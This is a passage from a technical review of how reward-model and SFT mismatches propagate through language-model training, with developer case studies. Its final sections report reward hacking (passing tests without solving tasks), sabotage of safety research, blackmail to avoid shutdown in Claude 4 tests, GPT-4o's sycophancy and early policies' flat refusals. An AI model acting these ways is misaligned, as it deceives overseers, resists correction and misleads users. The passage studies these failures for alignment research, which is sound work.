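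$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. If this policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to give the winning answer and twice as likely to give the losing one, the comparison counts six times. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy.

The method needs no new labels. A rater's choice between two given answers doesn't depend on which model wrote them, so the probability of that choice is the same in the numerator and denominator of the ratio and cancels. The calculation still requires the SFT model's probabilities, so the method can't use comparisons of answers from an unknown model.

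As the policy moves, a few comparisons get very large weights and the rest get weights near zero. For a single prompt, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is $C^2$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. By a standard approximation, $N$ weighted comparisons are equivalent to about $N/C^2$ unweighted ones. The language model experiments used 278,496 comparisons, which would be equivalent to about 2,800 unweighted ones at $C = 10$ and about 28 at $C = 100$.

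Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights. In place of $w$ they used

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so no comparison's weight can rise by more than 0.23%. A pair that has become a million times less likely loses only 1.4% of its weight, so the retrained reward model learns from almost the same data as the original. The language model experiments tested a far weaker correction than the experiment on a two-dimensional toy problem, which used unflattened weights. In the toy problem, retraining restored the reward model's accuracy and the policy came close to the best possible.

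Even so, the win rates rose. The table gives the percentage of answers that an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model scored above a reference answer. The same model had labelled the comparisons. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering short requests from the AlpacaFarm chatbot dataset.

| Task | Policy | DPO | PPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
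| TL;DR | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR | Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm | Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row is an average of three runs, and the other rows come from one run each. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the verdicts, the win rate of Pythia 1B on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. No people judged the answers.

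Extra data can't explain OCRM's gains, because it used the same comparisons as PPO and, on summaries, the same 300,000 generated answers. Extra compute probably doesn't explain them either. An OCRM run took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO, but PPO had already stopped improving.

A better explanation is that OCRM changes more than the reward model. Every 100,000 samples, it also moves the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy and resets the value model. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately, with one run each on Pythia 1B. PPO's win rate was 59.6%. Resetting the value model raised it to 60.0%, and moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% with two. Moving the reference alone therefore produced 88% of the gain from the full method with one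 retraining, or 65% of the gain with two. The remaining one to four points are not much larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was about two to three points.

The weights may not have produced even those remaining points. In another set of single runs, Ackermann and colleagues removed the cap and strengthened the correction by raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. The win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no upward trend. Their theory also calls for retraining after every policy update, but retraining more often gave worse results. They suggest that the value model, which starts afresh each time, needs many samples to become accurate.

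The missing control is a reward model retrained on the same comparisons without weighting them. Retraining alone may change the reward model's accidental errors, so a policy that had learned to exploit the old errors would stop earning reward for them.

### Why moving the KL reference might help

Moving the reference weakens the KL penalty, but this can't fully explain OCRM's advantage over PPO. Ackermann and colleagues improved PPO by tuning the penalty's strength, yet it never matched OCRM.

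In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue for another explanation, that exploits often occur at sharp peaks in the reward model's score, where a small change to an answer, such as its formatting, changes the score a lot. If similar answers have similar true rewards, a large gap between their scores means at least one score is wrong.

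Suppose two near-identical answers differ by at most 0.1 in true reward but by more than 2 in score, and that a share $P$ of the policy's pairs are like this. The paper's bound then implies that the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(2) - \sigma(0.1)\big)^2 P \approx 0.25\,P.$$

A policy that avoids sharp peaks produces fewer such pairs, so the same reward model is more accurate on its answers. In experiments on TL;DR, resetting the KL reference moved the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate.

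The paper also tests a direct method, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient. In one run, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with access to the right answers. The policy learned to fool the judge, and its true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew. The new penalty prevented this. The proof assumes continuous actions instead of text, and it doesn't cover regions where the reward model is flat but wrong.

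If this explanation is right, keeping the policy to outputs that the reward model scores accurately can reduce the mismatch without changing the reward model. OCRM's gains are therefore weak evidence that an outdated reward model was the problem.

### Training the reward model on the policy's answers

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, retrained the reward model on unlabelled answers from the trained policy, then trained a new policy starting from the SFT model. In their better version, the policy writes ten answers to each instruction and another model groups them by meaning. If the largest group is large enough, its highest-scoring answer becomes the winner of a synthetic comparison, and an answer from another group becomes the loser.

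The policies had 7 billion parameters, and people or simulated judges compared their answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. On AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions, the simulated win rate rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2%, and the human win rate from 55.1% to 57.4%. If the samples are treated as independent, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so either gain could be due to chance. The method also used a second full round of reinforcement learning, while the PPO figures came from earlier published work. A second round with an unchanged reward model would have been a fairer baseline.

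The synthetic labels are based on the assumption that the most common meaning is the best one. If seven of ten answers contain the same invented statistic, the new comparisons may favour answers that contain it. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method and found that it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1% with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with 62.9% for PPO. The weaker results may partly reflect differences between the two implementations.

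*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, which uses no synthetic labels. DIAL trains the reward model on the old comparisons while making the model's internal representations of old and new answers hard to tell apart. A second output, the critic, estimates the distance between the two sets of representations, and training reduces that distance. If the reward model has learned to separate good old answers from bad ones, the same boundary may also separate good new answers from bad ones.

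This can fail if the representations line up incorrectly. Wu and Choudhury give the example of an odd-one-out task where the right choice is a vegetable among fruits, followed by one where it is a fruit among vegetables. The reward model could match fruits to vegetables and keep the rule "not fruit", which is wrong for the second task.

Most tests of DIAL measured only reward model accuracy. With ten labelled safety examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones, for example, average accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. One experiment also trained a policy, using prompts from XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar. The true reward was therefore whether the policy complied or refused correctly. After each pass of PPO, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. Over three runs, the true reward rose faster than with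 a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out prompts.

This is the most direct test of the outdated-reward-model explanation, because the comparisons stayed the same and the true reward didn't come from another reward model. But it used one small safety dataset, and the adapted reward model also received extra training. A control reward model trained further on only the old comparisons would show whether the policy's answers made the difference.

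### Several reward models at once

An ensemble of reward models is meant to make the mismatch less harmful without removing it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

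In the invented example, suppose only one of five reward models scores exploits at 2, while the others correctly score them at 0. The mean is 0.4, the lowest score is 0, and the mean minus half the variance is 0.08. At $\beta = 0.5$, even using the mean would give a true reward of 0.767, compared with 0.680 using the faulty model alone. If all five models score exploits at 2, every rule gives 2 and the ensemble has no effect.

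Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the preference labels. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score or the variance penalty caused no visible overoptimisation. With clean labels, final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and with noisy labels they were about 75% higher. Using the mean score still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

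With PPO, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

The ensemble takes five times as much reward model training, and its members together have five times as many parameters. It still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, so the gains don't seem to come from size alone. A smaller distance from the SFT model can't explain the best-of-$n$ result, because $n$ fixes that distance.

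The five models shared their data and pretrained weights, and differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of the data. Errors on which they disagreed therefore came from randomness in training. The improvement is good evidence that such errors cause some overoptimisation. The overoptimisation that remained under PPO probably came largely from errors that all five models shared, which could include errors caused by the distribution shift.

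### Why DPO still overoptimises

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO can also suffer from overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

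Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the SFT model, and the smallest model's fell soonest. With weak constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in the same distance fitted them about equally well.

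This happens because the DPO loss depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's, so it does not directly determine the probability of any other answer. Suppose a model starts with the probabilities in the first row and learns from one comparison with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Winner | Loser | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.69 |
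| Policy A | 59.4% | 0.6% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Policy B | 0.99% | 0.01% | 99% | 0.49 |

Both policies make the winner 99 times as likely as the loser, so they have the same loss, but Policy B gives almost all its probability to answers that no rater compared. In RLHF, the reward model would score those answers, even if inaccurately. In DPO, those answers affect training only through how the network generalises from the answers in the data.

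Rafailov and colleagues confirmed this with a small network trained on a single comparison between two short sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both training sequences less likely and shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data. In the language models, however, win rates improved at first while the preferred answer's probability fell, so a fall isn't always harmful.

IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO, and with the 6.9-billion-parameter model it showed little or no decline. IPO's loss targets a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Correcting for answer length changed DPO's results but didn't stop overoptimisation, so a preference for long answers wasn't the only cause.

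Reweighting has not solved the problem either. Ackermann and colleagues tested weighted preference optimisation, which gives more weight in the DPO loss to comparisons of answers that the current policy is likely to write. The method beat DPO in three of four summarisation settings, by at most 3.3 points, and did worse than DPO in both AlpacaFarm settings. Its weights use only the current policy's probability rather than the ratio in OCRM, so they don't fully correct the mismatch.

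### Training the stages together

Another approach makes the dependence between the reward model and the policy part of the training problem. SAIL, a method from 2024, does this with a two-level formulation. Let $\pi_r$ be the best policy for a reward $r$ under the KL penalty. The two-level problem is

$$\min_r\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{y_w,\,y_l \sim \pi_r}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \pi_r = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}).$$

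The comparisons here come from the policy trained against the reward model, not from the SFT model. Changing $r$ therefore changes which pairs are sampled as well as how they are scored. Substituting $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$, as DPO does, reduces the two levels of optimization to one loss on the policy's own pairs, with an extra gradient term because those pairs change with the policy.

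That term has a drawback, since a policy can lower its loss by writing pairs that are easy to tell apart. The new pairs also need labels. If raters or a stronger model provide them, the method gains new information as well as a better match. If the policy's own implied reward provides them, existing errors in that reward can carry over into the labels.

Li, Zeng and colleagues proposed a joint method in 2024 that learns from demonstrations and preferences together, so that the reward model has to account for both. A simple loss of this kind adds an SFT term to DPO:

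$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_d \mid x),$$

where $y_d$ is the demonstrated answer. Suppose that in the DPO example the demonstrated answer is also the winner, and let $\lambda = 0.1$. The loss starts at 0.69 + 0.12 = 0.81. Policy A lowers it to 0.49 + 0.05 = 0.54, while Policy B raises it to 0.49 + 0.46 = 0.95. The added term therefore rules out the policy that DPO alone could not distinguish from the good one.

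The demonstrations also affect the implied reward. When $\log \pi_\theta$ is written in terms of that reward, as in the exact solution, the SFT term raises the reward of the demonstrated answer relative to the average for the policy's current answers. If the policy has drifted towards exploits that no demonstration contains, the SFT term lowers the reward of those exploits. A gain over the ordinary pipeline could therefore come from using the demonstrations twice, even if training the stages at the same time does not help.

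Several methods of 2025 and 2026 mix SFT and reinforcement learning in one run, usually with a verifiable reward. This can stop the model from losing what SFT taught it, which Niu and colleagues' theorems predict for separate stages, but it can also prevent recovery. Suppose a tenth of the example answers are wrong, the checker is perfect, and the model gives a right answer with probability $p$. A mixed run then maximises

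$$p + \lambda\,\big(0.9\log p + 0.1\log(1-p)\big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 0.949$ for $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.991$ for $\lambda = 0.1$. Reinforcement learning after SFT, with no KL penalty, would push $p$ towards 1. The mixed run keeps training the model on the wrong examples, so some of the fault remains unless $\lambda$ falls to zero by the end.

A fair trial of mixed training also needs a well-tuned sequential baseline. Kang et al. and Jin et al. found that too much SFT can hurt the final model, so a mixed method could outperform a poorly tuned baseline simply by avoiding an overlong SFT stage.

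### Bringing SFT data closer to the model's own answers

On-policy distillation directly removes exposure bias, SFT's mismatch between other writers' text and the model's own. The model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

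This method is close to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert, so the model learns what to do after its own mistakes. The teacher's probabilities also carry much more information than a single example answer, so comparing this method with ordinary SFT tests two changes at once. A cleaner baseline would use the same teacher's probabilities on text the teacher wrote.

Rewriting the example answers is a less direct remedy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, trained a rewriter to turn each solution into one that the original model would be more likely to write. Earlier methods show the model a solution and prompt it to rewrite it. Wang and colleagues point out that the model may be likely to write such text when following a rewriting prompt but unlikely to write it when it sees only the question.

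The rewriter was trained with GRPO. A rewrite received no reward unless its final answer was correct and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged its reasoning sound. A valid rewrite received more reward if the original model, given only the question, assigned it a high probability, and if it differed in meaning from other valid rewrites. When a rewrite failed the validity check, the original solution stayed in the SFT data.

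Mind the Gap tested its method on mathematics with three instruction-tuned models. The table shows the change in average score, in points, on mathematics and on general benchmarks. SDFT rewrites solutions by prompting, and Mind the Gap rewrites only the solutions to problems that the model fails to solve.

| Training | Llama 1B: maths / general | Llama 3B: maths / general | Mistral 7B: maths / general |
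|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | +3.0 / −4.7 | +2.9 / −8.0 | +4.8 / −7.8 |
| SDFT | +1.4 / −3.5 | +0.9 / −4.9 | +3.2 / −5.2 |
| Mind the Gap | +0.5 / −2.9 | +1.4 / −4.8 | +4.0 / −6.1 |
| GRPO | +0.5 / −1.5 | +0.9 / −2.0 | +2.9 / −4.3 |
| Trained rewriter | +2.7 / −1.4 | +2.2 / −2.0 | +5.9 / −3.0 |

The trained rewriter avoided between 62% and 74% of the loss in general performance from ordinary SFT, while keeping at least three-quarters of the gain in mathematics. It also required a much stronger judge and reinforcement learning on 50,000 problems beyond the 50,000 used for SFT. Better-checked reasoning might explain why Mistral gained more in mathematics than with ordinary SFT. It is less likely to explain the smaller general losses, which fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when training changes them less. Weaker learning can't explain those smaller losses either,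 because on all three models the rewriter improved mathematics more than GRPO did, with about the same general loss or less.

### Which causal claims survive

Overoptimisation does not require a separate reward model, since DPO overoptimises without one. The best-supported claim is that accidental errors in a single reward model cause part of the loss. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble members differed only in random choices, and best-of-$n$ sampling kept the distance from the SFT model fixed.

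Reward models may fail because they become outdated, but the trials haven't isolated this cause. Most of OCRM's gain came without a new reward model, Lang and colleagues' small gains didn't carry over reliably to other settings, and DIAL's policy experiment was narrow. It would help to test three versions of OCRM that all move the KL reference. One would keep the old reward model, one would retrain it without weights, and one would retrain it with weights.

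There is fairly good evidence that mismatched SFT examples cause forgetting. Wang and colleagues stopped after SFT, so it is still unclear whether these examples also make later reinforcement learning worse. None of these trials compared repairing the SFT data alone, repairing the reward model alone, and repairing both, so they cannot show whether the two mismatches compound.

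## Developers' own accounts of errors carried through training

Most of the experiments so far used small models, and many simulated the raters. Companies that offer assistants to the public train much larger models with real raters and users, and they sometimes explain what went wrong. These accounts are valuable because outsiders could not afford to repeat the training, but they are hard to check. A company rarely trains a second copy of its model without the suspected fault, so there is usually no control. It also chooses which failures to describe, and probably favours those it has understood and fixed. Companies generally keep the training data, reward models and intermediate checkpoints private.

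### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. They did no SFT on demonstrations and started the policy from a model trained to behave as if a fixed prompt were always present, so the faults they report come mainly from the reward model and its data.

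On answers like those in the training data, reward models for helpfulness were very well calibrated, meaning that the difference between two scores accurately predicted how often people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. When both answers scored above some threshold, the reward model picked the preferred one less often, and its accuracy kept falling as the threshold rose. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because two good answers tend to have similar scores, and even a perfectly calibrated model is then only slightly more accurate than chance.

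Bai and colleagues found clearer evidence of error in another test, in which they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only the first model. The two reward models agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first scored the policy's answers higher than the second did, which suggests the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first. Crowdworkers could also notice errors common to both models, and their ratings of later policies did not match the models' predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of that discrepancy to distribution shift.

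They blamed the decline on a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data. About once a week, they therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, added these comparisons to the existing ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They used several policies at once because reinforcement learning makes any one policy's answers less varied. Pooling the data and restarting the policy also worked best in the simulated repeated rounds.

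Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which is unusual in a developer's account. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers by early models. A second was trained on the same number, divided equally among those early answers, answers that an early reward model had selected from several samples, and answers by policies from the weekly rounds. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The amount of data can't explain the difference, but the newer answers were both better and closer to what the policy would later write, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

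After retraining, the reward model's accuracy still varied with the source of the answers. The final version chose the preferred answer in 74% of pairs from early models, 70% from the selected answers and 67% from the weekly policies. The newest answers were probably harder to tell apart because more of them were good.

The same project shows how a choice in data collection can cause a fault two steps later. Crowdworkers collecting harmlessness data tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful of two answers to continue the conversation. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but after the first exchange the comparisons contained little about how to respond well to a harmful request. Flat refusals were easy to learn and scored highly. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning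 partly fixed this. The fault could have arisen without any labelling mistakes, because the comparisons covered good answers poorly.

Policies sometimes learned despite a mismatch with the reward model's data. Almost all the comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models. Policies less than a fiftieth of that size still improved, although training was less stable for the smaller ones.

### Fresh comparisons and a lost skill in Llama 2

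*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes five successive RLHF versions. Meta kept collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers so that the reward model would stay accurate on them. It also started the reward model from a checkpoint of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge, out of concern that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. A reward model that hasn't learned a date, for example, can't distinguish the right date from an invented one.

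Meta trained the first versions of Llama 2-Chat without PPO, fine-tuning each one on best-of-$n$ answers from the latest model. Version 3 was trained only on version 2's answers. It was better overall but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, and reports that this fixed the problem and brought considerable improvements.

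According to Meta's report, each new version started again from the base model. If so, the weakness in rhyming must have come through the training answers rather than version 2's weights, probably because version 2 rarely wrote good rhymes or because the reward model rarely selected them. Restarting from the base model therefore doesn't fully protect against earlier faults if the new training data consist of the old policy's answers. The evidence is informal, since Meta found the regression by reading examples and published no figures for the repair.

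### Reward benchmarks and Qwen2.5

*Llama 2* also claims that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model. A year later, however, Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reported that, in repeated experiments, a higher score on reward model benchmarks did not necessarily lead to a better policy.

They publish no data on the trained policies, but they do show that the benchmarks rank reward models differently. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 94.1 on Reward Bench and Athene-RM-70B scored 88.3, but on RMB they scored 64.6 and 74.0. For trained policies, the evidence comes from the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues.

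Several of Alibaba's choices address mismatches between stages:

- The reward model learned from answers by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints, so it saw more than the SFT model's style.
- The reward model and the policy trained on the same set of prompts, which removes one of the shifts inside the pipeline.
- Reinforcement learning gave priority to prompts on which the reward model's scores varied most, in line with the later theory of reward variance.
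- For mathematics, code and other tasks that reward models judge poorly, the developers used about 150,000 DPO pairs, based on checks such as running the code or matching a known answer.

The report does not test these choices separately, so it's unclear how much each one helped.

### Less SFT in Llama 4, more rounds in DeepSeek-R1

Announcing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta said that SFT and DPO could over-constrain a model, restricting exploration during reinforcement learning and lowering accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta removed the SFT examples that other Llama models had rated easy, which made up more than half of the data, and trained only lightly on the rest. Meta's account agrees with the controlled tests of SFT quality. However, Meta did not publish a comparison with heavier SFT, and removing easy examples changed the content of the data as well as the amount.

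In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model learned to reason well, but that its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. The model had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Those checks covered only the final answer and the format, so unreadable reasoning did not lower the model's reward.

For the main R1 model, DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. It began with SFT on thousands of readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then generated new solutions with the resulting policy and kept about 600,000 after removing wrong or badly written ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

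Like Meta with Llama 2, DeepSeek passed skills from one R1 policy to the next by training on selected answers. This can preserve or remove a fault, depending on whether the selection detects it. DeepSeek filtered out answers that mixed languages, but there was no particular reason to expect Meta's reward model to preserve rhyming. In a later version of its report, DeepSeek says it used learned reward models only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because training against them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

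### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, in a short statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), places the cause in the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the balance between them shapes the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings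 of answers, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data.

OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy, because user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have made the model too sycophantic only when combined. Of these accounts, this one comes closest to describing compounding.

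An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the combined reward originally scores a candid answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, the starting model gives both equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$. Three proposed changes each reduce the candid answer's lead by 0.25. The exact solution gives these results:

| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Flattering answers after RL |
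|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| Any one | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| Any two | 0.10 | 26.9% |
| All three | −0.15 | 81.8% |

A team that tested each change alone would find fewer than three flattering answers in 100. The separate increases total about 8 percentage points, but the three changes together cause an increase of more than 81, even though their effects on reward simply add up.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, they seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users reward flattery, both the reward signal and the trial will favour a flattering model, so the trial was not an independent check.

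Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user trial was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. These measures mostly improve detection. For training, OpenAI promised in its first statement to revise how it collects and uses feedback, with much more weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

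The update almost certainly caused the change, since the earlier version was more balanced. How much each part of the update contributed is much less clear, because OpenAI published no results for versions without the user ratings or the other changes. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### A reward error that reached later SFT data

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless fault across several models and explains why they had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

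The main clue was ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That made the word about 78 times as frequent per response as it was elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with those words.

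Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. However, as creature words became more common in responses with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. The reward error had also affected prompts to which the reward was not applied.

OpenAI also describes a route from reinforcement learning back to SFT. Developers reuse some of the answers a policy writes in training as SFT examples, and some of the rewarded answers contained the verbal habit. A model trained on those examples becomes more likely to use the words in its own answers. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

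OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered words for creatures out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress these mentions.

The evidence for the faulty reward is fairly strong, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and saw the habit grow during training. The evidence for the SFT route is weaker. OpenAI found goblins in the data, so the habit could have spread that way, but it reports no comparison with a GPT-5.5 model trained on filtered data. GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the faulty reward, since its training started before OpenAI had identified the cause.

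This fault was unusually easy to trace because anyone can count the uses of a rare word. Overconfidence or a slight political slant could pass through the same stages and be harder to detect.

### Safety training in chats and failures in agentic tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of reward hacking in some of the coding environments the company uses to train its models. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to pass tests without solving the tasks, and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging AI safety research. Later safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but much of the bad behaviour remained in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts with less supervision.

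This is a more serious case of the shift from training prompts to users' prompts, because the safety rewards never penalised misconduct in agentic tasks.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap in Anthropic's released models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The great majority of the safety training data for those models was ordinary chats without tool use, which had been enough for models that people used mainly in chats.

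Kutasov and colleagues tried to close the gap with supervised fine-tuning. Their tests measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional SFT data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with better ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
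| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice chats without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

Examples of correct behaviour in very similar situations helped surprisingly little. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour helped much more, even in chats where the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Almost all of the benefit depended on the rewrite in the last row, which made each answer fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude more closely.

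In one failed variant, Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to select training examples, and the results were worse than when another language model did the filtering. They think the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated on what counts as appropriate behaviour in these situations. If so, the policy and the reward model had the same fault, perhaps because both had seen so little agentic data, and more reinforcement learning against that reward model would have been unlikely to repair the policy. No experiment combined good and bad versions of the two models, so it is unknown whether their faults did more harm together.

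Another experiment followed four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. One had only generic SFT. The other three had also trained on documents about Anthropic's principles, and two of those had higher-quality SFT on harmlessness or on the model's values. Reinforcement learning on harmlessness improved the baseline, but the other three kept their advantage. In the experiment with corrupted mathematics examples, by contrast, reinforcement learning removed almost all the differences between starting points. That experiment used an answer key to penalise every wrong answer, while the harmlessness rewards probably covered fewer of the situations in the final tests.

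Kutasov and colleagues conclude that gaps in safety training largely caused the behaviour of Claude 4, not harmful lessons from other parts of training. One of their reasons is that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning even in the baseline run, but that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness. It left out the coding and other capability training that might have taught the harmful lessons. The November 2025 study shows that such training can have this effect, at least when a model learns to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning reward hacking where the environment encourages it.

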